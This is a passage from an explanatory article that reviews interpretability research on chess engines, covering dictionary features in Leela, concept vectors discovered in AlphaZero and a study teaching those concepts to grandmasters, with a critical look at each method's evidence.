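The first feature is nearly always right when it is active, but it is active for only about one preferred move in 60. Lin and colleagues attribute such results mainly to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one human idea among many narrower features. This feature might respond only to a certain kind of preferred move, in which case its label is true but omits what distinguishes those moves from the other 98% of preferred moves.

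Precision also has to be compared with chance. Only one square in 64 is the start square of the preferred move, so a feature active at random would have a precision of 1.6%. Half the squares have the same colour as the king's square, so random activity would give a precision of 50% for the second rule. A recall of 8.6% for that rule means its feature is active on fewer than three of those 32 squares, and something other than colour must determine which ones.

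The 21 features are a selection, so their scores don't show how many of the half million have a clear meaning. Accurate reconstruction is also weak evidence, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having learned meaningful directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the dictionary stays at or near its random starting values. A version that could adjust its random directions only slightly reconstructed the activations about as well as a fully trained one, and sometimes better. Lin and colleagues compared their features with neurons. Comparing them with features from a partly random dictionary of this kind would be a stricter test.

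Another way to catch a wrong label is to amplify the feature and see whether the network's moves change as expected if the label is right. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) did this with Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3. They used positions in which the network predicts a blunder when set to a low rating and the best move when set to a high one. For each of many concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, they amplified the autoencoder features most closely associated with it. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features, with the strength set by the same procedure, raised it only to 16.3%.

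Amplifying the features associated with a concept also made the network's moves address that concept more often. Without amplification, 93.7% of its moves at the lower ratings ignored the concept, for example by neither moving nor defending a threatened piece. Amplifying the associated features reduced this to 48.6%, compared with 83.8% for random features. This is good evidence that the chosen features affect these decisions, but, as with AlphaZero's concept vectors, it does not fully confirm the labels, because features that improve play in general would have a similar effect.

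### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues used their dictionary to examine the position mentioned earlier, in which Leela's policy prefers another move to an immediate checkmate. White's queen on h3 can give mate by capturing the pawn on h7, supported by a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 can't defend the pawn because Black's own knight on g7 blocks it. The policy's first choice is a pawn capture on g7 that also gives check. Its other main candidates are the mate and a queen capture on d7.

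For each of these moves, they built what they call a reasoning pathway, a diagram of the features that matter most for the move and how they affect each other. They began by changing one feature at a time and running the rest of the network as usual:

new activations = old activations + α × feature activation × feature direction

Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution. They recorded how much this changed the move's probability and kept the 200 features with the largest effects. Then they removed each of these features again and drew an arrow from it to every later one whose activation changed by more than 10%. Finally, they grouped features with similar meanings to make the diagram readable.

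The pathway for the mate contains three Lorsa features, from different layers, that pass information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues blocked this transfer, the probability of the mate fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. When they subtracted all three features twice (α = −2), it fell to 0.7%. Subtracting a feature twice removes its usual contribution and then adds the opposite. Lin and colleagues justify this stronger intervention by noting that several features across the layers do much the same job, so removing one has little effect. Even so, the drop to 0.7% does not measure how much the network normally relies on these three.

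A test of the rook's defence is more convincing. One Lorsa feature marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank. It was active on g7, where the knight blocks the rook, but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn. The mating move became less likely, as expected from the feature's label. Its probability fell to 9.3%, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 weakened or switched off.

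To find out why the network does not favour the mate more strongly, they looked at White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in it. Removing the pawn from the board made the policy almost certain of the mate. Leaving the pawn in place but removing the feature that detects it on g2 had nearly the same effect:

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed | Pawn feature removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
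| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence. They argue that the g2 pawn makes the position appear stable because it protects the queen on h3 and shields the king, and that this makes the network less sensitive to an immediate win. As evidence, they cite how two later features changed when the pawn feature was removed. A feature for queen exchanges weakened by 37%, which they interpret as the queen no longer appearing protected, and a feature for rook or queen threats to the king moved from g2 to g7.

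The g2 pawn almost certainly affects the choice, but how it does so is much less certain. Pushing the queen-exchange feature down directly (α = −2) raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 for removing the pawn feature. Copying the threat feature to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points, compared with about 35. Most of the effect must therefore come through other paths in the network. The queen-exchange feature also correlates only imperfectly (0.52) with whether the queen is protected.

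The capture on d7 is a further problem for this account. If the network moved the queen because the queen no longer appeared protected, both queen moves should become more attractive. Instead, the capture on d7 practically disappeared, and its raw score, which does not depend on the scores of the other moves, fell from 1.95 to −2.24. A simpler explanation is that White's king is more exposed without the g2 pawn, so the network scores moves lower if they do not end the game at once. That would make the mate stand out even if the network had not previously overrated White's defence.

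BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles and missed only about 80. In the other cases that Lin and colleagues describe, the network chose the right move, so those cases can't show whether its mistakes have a common cause. Repeating the analysis on the 80 failures would show this. The diagnosis would have much better support if weakening features for the king's defenders led BT4 to find the mate in most of these puzzles, and weakening equally influential features for other pieces did not.

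They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two preferred moves across many positions. The average overlap was 7%, or about 13 shared features, but only 1.6% when the network strongly favoured one move. The network therefore seems to evaluate different moves largely in parallel, using different features. In the later layers, the influential features also concentrate on the squares where the move starts and ends. BT4's design makes this likely, because it calculates each move's score from the activations for those two squares.

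### Choosing a method

A probe is still the best choice for a concept that someone can define, because it needs no dictionary and its score has a clear meaning. Factorisation is useful for a first look at a network like AlphaZero's because a person can inspect all 36 factors in a layer, although rare or complicated features will probably be mixed together. A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed inventory of one layer. To explain how a network chose a particular move, researchers need transcoders and something like Lorsa, because a method that covers only the MLPs can't follow information from one square to another.

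The more detailed methods also take more work and can go wrong in more ways. In BT4, 30 features per square are active in each of the 30 substitutes, so a single position has 57,600 activations to consider. Lin and colleagues found that language models could not yet label the features reliably, even when given the board and the active squares. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list further problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that are never active, duplicates, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. Training a second dictionary is therefore worthwhile before putting much effort into a surprising feature. A feature that appears in both dictionaries but fits no known rule might be an idea people have no word for, or just a mixture of familiar ones. Telling these apart requires methods designed to look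 for new knowledge.

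## Extracting concepts that humans may lack

Schut and colleagues designed a method for finding knowledge in AlphaZero that people don't have. They first described it in the 2023 preprint that also contains their amplification experiments. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), keeps the method, moves the tests on known concepts to an appendix and presents the work with people as a proof of concept. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), explains the individual steps most clearly.

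Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" that has to be useful for some task and should contain nothing irrelevant. They are interested in concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. These include new ways of using familiar ideas, so a concept can count as new even if a chess player could describe every part of it in ordinary terms.

### Choosing the positions

Schut describes a search for concepts that begins with 1,308 games AlphaZero played against itself. To vary the games, the researchers started them from many different openings, because after training AlphaZero always plays the same moves from the same position on the same hardware. They then compared two versions of the network from the final stages of training, 75 Elo points apart. They kept the 3,974 positions where the two policies preferred different moves and the stronger version's evaluation depended on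 which move was played.

AlphaZero was already stronger than any human at both checkpoints, so whatever it learned between them may be beyond human knowledge. The stronger checkpoint has a modest advantage, with an expected score of about 0.6 per game against the weaker one.

But the two versions disagreed when choosing moves by policy alone, without the search AlphaZero uses to play at a superhuman level. A policy can miss moves that people find easily, as Leela's did when it ranked a pawn capture above a mate in one. In some of the 3,974 positions, the weaker version may therefore have missed an ordinary tactic.

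### Turning a plan into a vector

Most of the concepts in the earlier sections are static: they are present or absent in a single position. Schut and colleagues looked for dynamic concepts, which appear over a sequence of positions. Schut compares this to driving, where being on the highway is static and accelerating is dynamic. For example, a chess plan might gradually make a player's pieces more active, and other plans with the same aim should change the network's activations in a similar way.

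For each position, they ran AlphaZero's search and took the line of play that it rated best. They contrasted this with lines that the search had explored and rated worse, going by their values or their numbers of visits. If two lines had similar values and visits, they ignored the pair, since the choice between them could be arbitrary. They then looked for the sparsest vector v that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected line at every depth:

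minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v₁₆₃₈₄|

such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every depth t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activations of one layer after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the activations of that layer after t moves of the rejected line. The dot means a weighted sum, as in a linear probe. Unlike a probe, the method needs no labels, because the search determines which line should score higher.

Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the method reverses the inequality, and v represents what the plan avoids. The input is always from the perspective of the player to move, so "my pieces are active" refers to a different player after every move. If a concept concerns only the player with the plan, the method compares every second position.

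The problem as printed has a useless solution, which is to set every weight in v to zero. Both sides of each inequality are then zero, so all the inequalities hold, and the sum to be minimised is as small as it can be. The actual calculation must have excluded this solution. A common remedy is to require a margin, so that the chosen line must score at least 1 higher than the rejected one.

A made-up layer with two activations shows how the method works with such a margin. Rejected line A differs from the chosen line starting at the first move, while rejected line B has the same first move but differs later.

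| Comparison | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line A, after move 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Line A, after move 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Line B, after move 2 | (4, 2) | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |

With line A alone, the conditions are 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1. Adding them gives v₁ ≥ 0.5, so the sparsest solution is (0.5, 0), which uses only the first activation. Line B adds the condition v₂ ≥ 1, which (0.5, 0) does not meet, so that vector separates the chosen line from A but not from B. The first condition then requires v₁ ≥ 1, and the solution becomes (1, 1).

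This is why Schut and colleagues also use rejected lines that branch off later, up to a limit five steps before the end of the chosen line. Even so, the real problem has far fewer inequalities than weights. A chosen line ten positions long, with rejected lines branching off at five successive points from the start, gives 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 40 inequalities for 16,384 weights. Some vector will almost always satisfy them all, and the sparsest one needs at most 40 nonzero weights. A vector's success on the position it came from is therefore no evidence that it represents anything, so it has to work in other positions too.

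### Tests on known concepts

To check that the optimisation can find real concepts, Schut and colleagues first applied it to concepts with labels. For a static concept such as the presence of a rook, they required positions with the concept to score higher than positions without it. For the themes of the Strategic Test Suite, they compared lines of play, as in the search for new concepts. They fitted each vector on 80% of the data and measured how often the inequalities held on the rest. These are the results, in percent, for the last layer before the network splits (layer 19, counting from 0) and for a layer in the policy branch (layer 23):

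| Known concepts | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types of piece | 99 | 99 |
| Stockfish terms | 76 | 77 |
| Strategic Test Suite themes | 92 | 90 |
| Individual openings | 99 | 99 |

A random vector would satisfy about half of the inequalities, so 76% is only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The result for pieces is less impressive than it looks because the input already has a separate grid for each type of piece, so the network only has to preserve that information. The 92% for strategic themes is the most relevant number because those concepts are dynamic and harder to define.

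The method also needs few examples, which matters because examples of an unknown concept are hard to collect. For pieces, ten were often enough to come close to the accuracy with the full training set, and Schut reports similar results for the strategic themes. These tests show that the method can find a direction when someone has already grouped the examples correctly. When it looks for new concepts, it has only a single position whose theme nobody knows, so it has to rely on the filters instead.

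### What one vector per plan leaves out

Each vector is supposed to represent one concept that explains a whole plan, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several. If a queen manoeuvre both defends a pawn and prepares an attack, the sparsest vector could represent either purpose or a mixture of the two. Contrasting the chosen line with several rejected lines reduces this problem, but a rejected line may well be worse for both defending and attacking.

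Requiring the chosen line to score higher at every depth also excludes some concepts. Suppose a player gives up a knight to win a rook four moves later. The gain in material explains the sacrifice, but a vector for material would score the chosen line lower than a quiet alternative until the rook is captured. To explain the sacrifice, the method would need a concept that scores the chosen line higher from the first move onward, such as an exposed enemy king.

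As with the puzzle themes, a vector may also just track who is winning, since the search favors highly rated lines. Like a sparse probe, the method can miss concepts that a weighted sum can't capture or that are spread over many squares.

### Teaching a weaker network

To test whether a vector picks out positions that share something useful, Schut and colleagues tried to teach the concept to an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero. They ran the search on other positions and collected those in which the vector scored the chosen line at least as high as a rejected one at every depth. They call these positions prototypes and split them randomly into training and test sets.

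The student should understand chess but not yet know the concept. To choose one, they calculated how often its policy preferred the same move as the fully trained teacher's:

overlap = prototypes with the same preferred move / all prototypes tested

As the student, Schut and colleagues used the latest checkpoint whose overlap with the teacher was below 0.2. With 50 prototypes, the student could agree with the teacher on at most nine. They report that this requirement removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. A network with random weights would agree with AlphaZero on hardly any position, so the requirement can exclude a concept only if there is also a limit on how weak the student may be. Presumably, for most candidates, every student strong enough to be allowed agreed with the teacher too often.

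Training then adjusted the student's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the teacher's on the training prototypes. The quantity to minimise, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is for each position the sum over all moves of

teacher's probability × ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives two moves 80% and 20% and the student gives them 50% each, the sum is 0.19. When the student reaches 70% and 30%, it falls to 0.03. For comparison, Schut and colleagues trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games that had a meaningful plan.

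The student learned to match the teacher on unseen prototypes much faster when it trained on prototypes than on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. Memorising the training positions can't explain this, because the test positions were different.

But prototypes were also better training material when students were tested on random positions, which is odd if each set teaches one particular idea. The prototypes may just be instructive positions, where one plan is clearly better than the others and a weak network has a lot to learn. Training a student on one concept's prototypes and testing it on another's would help separate the two explanations. If the student improved equally on both concepts, the vector would have selected good exercises without isolating a concept.

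The test partly guards against a vector that only tracks who is winning. Such a vector's prototypes would be positions of every kind, so training on them should help little more than training on random positions.

The published learning curves use a student from 16,000 steps into training, which by Kramnik's account still lost pieces in exchanges. Any club player might know well a concept that such a weak player doesn't, so passing this filter doesn't show that a concept is new to people.

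### Comparing the vector with human games

The novelty filter is meant to pick out concepts that humans may lack. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games, then tested which set of activations better reconstructed the concept vector.

To do this, they arranged each set in a matrix Z, with one row for each position and one column for each activation. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, turns such a matrix into an ordered list of directions at right angles to one another. The first k directions give the best possible approximation of the activations that uses only k directions. The novelty score compares how well the two lists rebuild the concept vector:

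novelty = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions

Suppose a layer has three activations and the concept vector is (2, 1, 0). AlphaZero's first two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the human ones are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With errors measured as the squared length of whatever is left over, the scores are:

| k | Error, human | Error, AlphaZero | Novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
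| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The human directions cannot produce the 2, so the vector counts as novel. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried.

The formula in the journal version almost certainly uses U by mistake where it should use V. In the decomposition Z = UΣVᵀ, each column of U has one number per position (17,184 in the comparison of the two sets of games), and each column of V has one number per activation (16,384). A concept vector also has one number per activation, so only the columns of V can rebuild it. The calculation can't be carried out as printed, so the mistake is probably only in the notation.

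The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability stage. For 1,000 candidates, the two filters together would work out like this:

| Stage | Removed | Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All candidates | | 1,000 |
| Student must not know the concept | 976 | 24 |
| Novelty score must be positive | 6 or 7 | 17 or 18 |

Nearly all the filtering happens in the stage that uses no human data. The novelty filter accepts almost three quarters of the concept vectors that reach it, and any positive score passes. AlphaZero's directions also start with an advantage, because the concept vectors come from positions in its games.

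One concept that survived is, roughly, the manoeuvring of pieces from one side of the board to the other. In Schut and colleagues' example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep White's advantage. The researchers found links between another concept and two known ones, White's space and recapturing. These links help to describe the concept, but they also suggest that it combines familiar ideas.

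### Do people lack the idea or the positions?

The general evidence that AlphaZero has such knowledge comes from comparing ranks. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its rows. If three positions have the activations (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), the rank is 2, because the third row is the sum of the other two. Schut and colleagues treat the rank as a rough measure of the number of concepts. They calculated it for 17,184 positions from each source, and used the results to decide which layers to search:

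| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games have 412 more directions than human games, a difference of 5%, so at least 412 directions in AlphaZero's set are missing from the human one. The human set may also contain directions that AlphaZero's lacks, though ranks can't show how many. AlphaZero's network computed any such directions itself, since it processed both sets of games. A direction's absence from a set of games is therefore weak evidence that the players lack a concept.

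AlphaZero's games might simply contain more varied positions. Schut and colleagues argue against this, noting that the rank of the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games, but input rank is a poor measure of variety. There are 736 possible combinations of piece type, colour and legal square, and both ranks are close to that number. (The input also has room for earlier positions, but ranks this low suggest that the comparison left them out or that they added almost nothing.) Once nearly every piece has appeared on nearly every square somewhere in the sample, new arrangements of pieces can hardly raise the rank any further.

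They can still raise the rank deeper in the network. Suppose the input has one number for a bishop on d3 and one for a knight on g7. Human games contain positions with only the bishop (1, 0) or only the knight (0, 1), while AlphaZero's games also contain positions with both (1, 1). The input rank is 2 for both sets. If a later layer keeps these two numbers and adds a third that is 1 only when both pieces are present, the human positions become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), still with rank 2. AlphaZero's set also includes (1, 1, 1), which raises its rank to 3. The extra direction shows that AlphaZero reached a combination that people did not, but a person shown that position might understand it well.

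The size of the gap is also hard to judge without knowing how much ranks vary between samples. There are more positions than activations, so the number of positions doesn't cap the rank. But both ranks at layer 19 are far below the maximum, so they might keep rising as positions are added. A single strange position can add a direction, which counts as much toward the rank as one from a pattern that occurs in thousands of games. Comparing two samples of human games, perhaps from different periods or openings, would show whether a gap of 412 is unusual.

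The novelty score improves on the rank because it applies to a particular vector, but it depends on the same two sets of games. A vector could count as novel because AlphaZero reaches blocked positions with the queens still on the board more often than people do, even if grandmasters know how to play them. The score could also reject a real discovery if people often reach a position but always choose the wrong plan. The position's activations are then in the human set too, and the human directions may easily rebuild the vector.

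A good control would be to fit vectors for known strategic themes to positions from AlphaZero's games and run them through the filter. If about three quarters passed, the filter would be detecting where the positions came from. Matching the two sets of positions for material and stage of the game would also remove some of the more obvious differences between them.

Even in a familiar position, people may miss AlphaZero's move for reasons other than lacking a concept. The blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* makes this objection with one of the examples from the preprint. The natural move is to develop White's bishop to e3 at once. AlphaZero first plays it to g5 to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn move to h6, then retreats it to e3. Provoking a weakness like this is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues also say. It is so strong here because of a line several moves later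 in which White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better in that line if Black's pawn is on h6, but losing if it is still on h7.

A grandmaster could therefore think of the bishop move, fail to see the queen sacrifice, and reject the plan. The post argues that players often know the ideas in a position but miss a critical move or weigh the ideas wrongly, so the gap may be mostly in calculation. This explanation is plausible for that example but fits the queen's retreat to c1 less well, because the difficulty there seems to be considering the plan at all.

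If calculation is the problem, seeing the critical line should help a player in that position but do little for the next one. If the player lacks a concept, studying several prototypes should help in new positions where none of the same lines occur. Schut and colleagues tested this second prediction with four grandmasters.

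## Teaching the extracted concepts to people

Four leading players took part in the study: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three had Elo ratings between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth was between 2600 and 2700. Schut and colleagues thank them by name in the preprint but keep their scores anonymous. The study tested whether players this strong could pick up a concept from a few of AlphaZero's positions without being told what it was.

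### The three phases

In the first phase, each grandmaster had two hours to solve a set of puzzles at home. Each player got four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, could spend at most ten minutes on each puzzle, and wrote down their moves and reasoning. In the second phase, the players spent an hour with the same puzzles and AlphaZero's preferred lines, taken from searches of up to 10,000 simulations. In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts.

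Coaches also teach with themed puzzles, and examples avoid the risk that a written description misstates the concept. Schut and colleagues randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. They had removed positions where AlphaZero's evaluation seemed unreliable, and kept only those where the slightly weaker AlphaZero's policy ranked a different move first.

An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The right move for the wrong reason counted as a mistake.

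| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

The preprint gives only percentages, and the journal version gives the counts. For the fourth grandmaster's last phase, the journal version prints 7 of 15, but that is 47%, which doesn't fit the 6-percentage-point improvement printed beside it. The table therefore uses 7 of 16. This change hardly affects the total.

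### How strong the result is

If the players' chance of solving a puzzle had not changed, the phases would differ by 11 or more, in either direction, about 4% of the time. The players probably improved, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 39 percentage points.

This calculation treats the 104 answers as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they come from only four people and 13 concepts. The first grandmaster, whose score started at zero and so could not fall, accounts for 5 of the 11 extra puzzles solved. The other three together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40, a change that chance could easily produce.

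Schut and colleagues also analyse the results by concept. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Their paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error can't be right. The gains are whole numbers that add up to 11, and with eight rises and two falls, they vary least if there are five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. Even then the standard error is 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The evidence is weaker if only the direction of each change is counted, because chance alone would split ten changes at least as unevenly as eight to two 11% of the time.

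### What else could have raised the scores

The study had no control group, so it can't separate learning a concept from getting better at this kind of test. The puzzles used before and after the teaching were also different. Allocating them at random prevents systematic bias, but with four puzzles per concept, one set can easily be harder than the other.

The marking is a bigger problem, because the study used AlphaZero to decide which answers were correct as well as to select the positions and supply the lessons. In the second phase, the grandmasters saw 12 or 16 of its answers, and they could have noticed that it tends to play quiet moves, gives little weight to a pawn and rarely plays the obvious move. A player who learned only these tendencies would do better in the third phase without having learned any of the concepts.

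A player can match AlphaZero's move without playing well. In one endgame puzzle, AlphaZero pushes a pawn to g4, which forces a draw. The position is a draw anyway, so another drawing move would be no better by AlphaZero's evaluation. The grandmaster objected that Black could keep playing at no risk and hope for a mistake, and called g4 "practically definitely a wrong move". In another puzzle, several moves draw and the grandmaster couldn't see any plan to learn from. Schut and colleagues accept this as a shortcoming of their puzzle selection.

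The journal version acknowledges that the lessons may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, but says this is less likely with top players, who look for such moves all the time. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that the players just tried harder, but it doesn't address the possibility that they learned what kind of moves AlphaZero prefers, which strong players might be especially quick to do.

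The study may have understated how much the grandmasters learned. In the third phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which counted as wrong. They also had only an hour for the lessons and could not try out their own moves against AlphaZero to see what was wrong with them.

Schut and colleagues trained the AI student on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, but the study of human players had no equivalent. One could be added by teaching each player some concepts and not others, then testing them on both. If scores rose just as much on the untaught concepts, the players would have learned AlphaZero's style rather than the specific concepts. A second group would study AlphaZero's answers to positions unrelated to the tested concepts. Half the players should start with one set of puzzles and half with the other, and a strong engine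 should score every answer by how much it worsens the position.

Such a study would have to be much larger. Suppose ordinary AlphaZero positions raised scores to 35% and concept positions raised them to 46%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 300 answers per group, or about 25 players solving 12 puzzles each. It could recruit ordinary grandmasters, since there aren't fifty players at Kramnik's level and a concept that is new to world champions should be new to other grandmasters too.

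### A concept that one grandmaster seemed to learn

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before the lesson and two of four after it. In the first of these puzzles, described in the previous section, AlphaZero plays its bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move to h6, then retreats it to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3.

The pawn on h6 matters because of the queen sacrifice several moves later. After Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4 and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black's other knight then jumps to g4, opening the diagonal from Black's bishop to the queen. White takes the knight and gives up the queen for a total of a knight, a bishop and a pawn. On the beginner's scale, White has traded 9 points for 7, but White is still better because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable.

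The sacrifice is only one branch of AlphaZero's analysis, though. In its main line, Black exchanges knights on f3 before playing h6. In the published comment, the grandmaster doesn't mention the sacrifice and praises the bishop move for ordinary reasons: it makes a later Black pawn advance less effective and gives White's g-pawn something to attack.

In the second puzzle, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move to d2. The move stops a black knight from reaching e4 and prepares to push the b-pawn in front of White's king, which players normally avoid. The grandmaster had wanted to advance a pawn on the other side of the board. In the third phase, the same grandmaster found a bishop move that ties a black rook to defending a pawn. In another position, they found a bishop move for Black that stops White's pawn from advancing to f4.

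All four moves improve a piece or hold the opponent back (prophylaxis). Schut and colleagues describe the concept as combining these ideas with tactics, but admit that it may not be clear what makes the examples one distinct concept.

A change from zero to two out of four is also weak evidence of learning. Across both phases, the grandmasters solved 36% of the puzzles. A player with a constant 36% chance of solving each puzzle would solve none of four and then at least two of four about 8% of the time. Among 13 concepts, we would therefore expect about one such case even if nobody learned anything.

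### A concept that another did not learn

The preprint also describes a failure. The concept was roughly to value space and active pieces above material. In the first phase, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, pushing a pawn to g4, in a position where White is a pawn down. After the lesson, the grandmaster summarised the idea well, saying that White can take its time because Black has no active moves, but had missed a queen move to g2 that supports a slow pawn advance.

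In the third phase, White could again play for space instead of winning back material, this time by pushing the a-pawn. The grandmaster considered but rejected this move because Black could play the rook to c5 and keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluates the rook as badly placed on c5 and keeps advancing the a-pawn to weaken Black's pawn structure. If Black continues carelessly, White advances the d-pawn to attack the rook.

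Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster probably didn't learn the concept, and suggest that it is inherently difficult or needs more examples. But this player had found the first move unaided and could explain the plan. In the second position, the player misjudged whether the rook on c5 was good enough to justify giving up on the material, a mistake that even someone who knows that activity can compensate for a pawn could make.

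### New concepts or new priorities

Schut and colleagues partly share this view. They suggest that human players learn rules such as "control the centre, develop your pieces, bring your king to safety", and that these rules influence which ideas players consider in a position. AlphaZero never learned such rules. It gives less weight to material and more to space and activity than people do, and it switches easily from one side of the board to the other. On this account, people and AlphaZero share many concepts but differ in when they apply them.

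The players' comments mostly fit this. In one puzzle, a grandmaster sacrificed a bishop on h7 for an attack that leads only to a draw, while AlphaZero quietly protected a pawn and kept its advantage. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the sacrifice "too emotional" and described AlphaZero's choice as strong but within the human perspective. Other comments don't fit, describing moves as "something new" or "not natural". But these comments are about single moves, and an unexpected move can come from a familiar idea.

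Some differences between human play and AlphaZero's don't come from chess knowledge. People choose lines that are difficult for a human opponent, simplify when they are ahead and avoid positions they can't calculate. AlphaZero plays as if its opponent were as strong as itself, and it doesn't get tired.

Schut and colleagues can accept all this and still call the concepts new, because they count new uses of familiar ideas, but this broad definition makes the claim easier to satisfy. The narrower claim, that the ideas themselves are new, could be tested by comparing the examples with a sentence of advice such as "in blocked positions, prefer space to a pawn". The advice should help about as much as the examples if the players only needed different priorities. The case for a new concept would be much stronger if the players learned something from the examples that no such sentence contains.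 The evidence so far favours the view that they only needed different priorities.

### Turning engine judgements into rules

The grandmasters never got a description of what they were supposed to learn. Two projects from October 2026 try to supply descriptions, one as rules and the other as prose.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* introduces BinProp, a method in which a language model writes short programs, called motifs, that return yes or no for any position. BinProp runs each new motif on 100,000 positions that are good for the player to move and 100,000 that are bad. For instance, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the two percentages differ by more than one point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one. After 100 attempts, each language model had between 11 and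 44 motifs.

To explain why one move is better than another, BinProp compares positions that Stockfish reaches after each move and picks the motifs that best separate them. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* tests the chosen motifs on 24 further positions. Eight come after the good move and keep the advantage, and eight come after the weaker move. The last eight come after the good move and a later error that loses the advantage, so they look much like the first eight. A motif's score is its accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. This gives a low score to rules such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which can separate the examples by accident but remains true after the advantage is lost.

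All eight language models scored higher than when they were simply asked for motifs. The best score was the 0.296 mentioned earlier. But flipping a coin for every position would get about half of each group right and average 0.35 on the worst group. The motifs can score lower than that because many of them give the same answer for nearly all of the related positions, so they get at least one group almost entirely wrong. Most of these explanations therefore don't reliably distinguish the good move from the bad one. Choosing the best motif for each position with hindsight, from all eight models, would score 0.66, so better explanations are often available.

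Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting and preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices. The confidence interval, from 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so the result is consistent with no preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time, which shows that it is hard to grade explanations by preference. BinProp also improved the scores in Go, where one motif compares how many stones each side has in groups that are close to capture.

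BinProp doesn't use an engine's internals, so a motif can match Stockfish's evaluations without reflecting how Stockfish computes them. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* states this limit explicitly. An advantage of expressing motifs as programs is that they don't need names. One motif compares the share of each side's legal moves that risk losing the moving piece, which is easy to check but isn't a standard chess idea.

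### Turning a network's activations into prose

The second project does start from a network's activations. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connect a Leela transformer to a small general-purpose language model and call the result Queen. Given a position, Queen writes an explanation, recommends a move and predicts how play will continue.

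Leela has 15 layers and the language model has 36. Connecting layers pass each Leela layer's activations to a point twice as deep in the language model, so that it can use information from both early and late stages of Leela's processing. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained only these connecting layers and new tokens for squares and pieces. They used questions whose answers a program could verify, such as which pieces stand on the g-file or which moves give check after a given sequence of moves.

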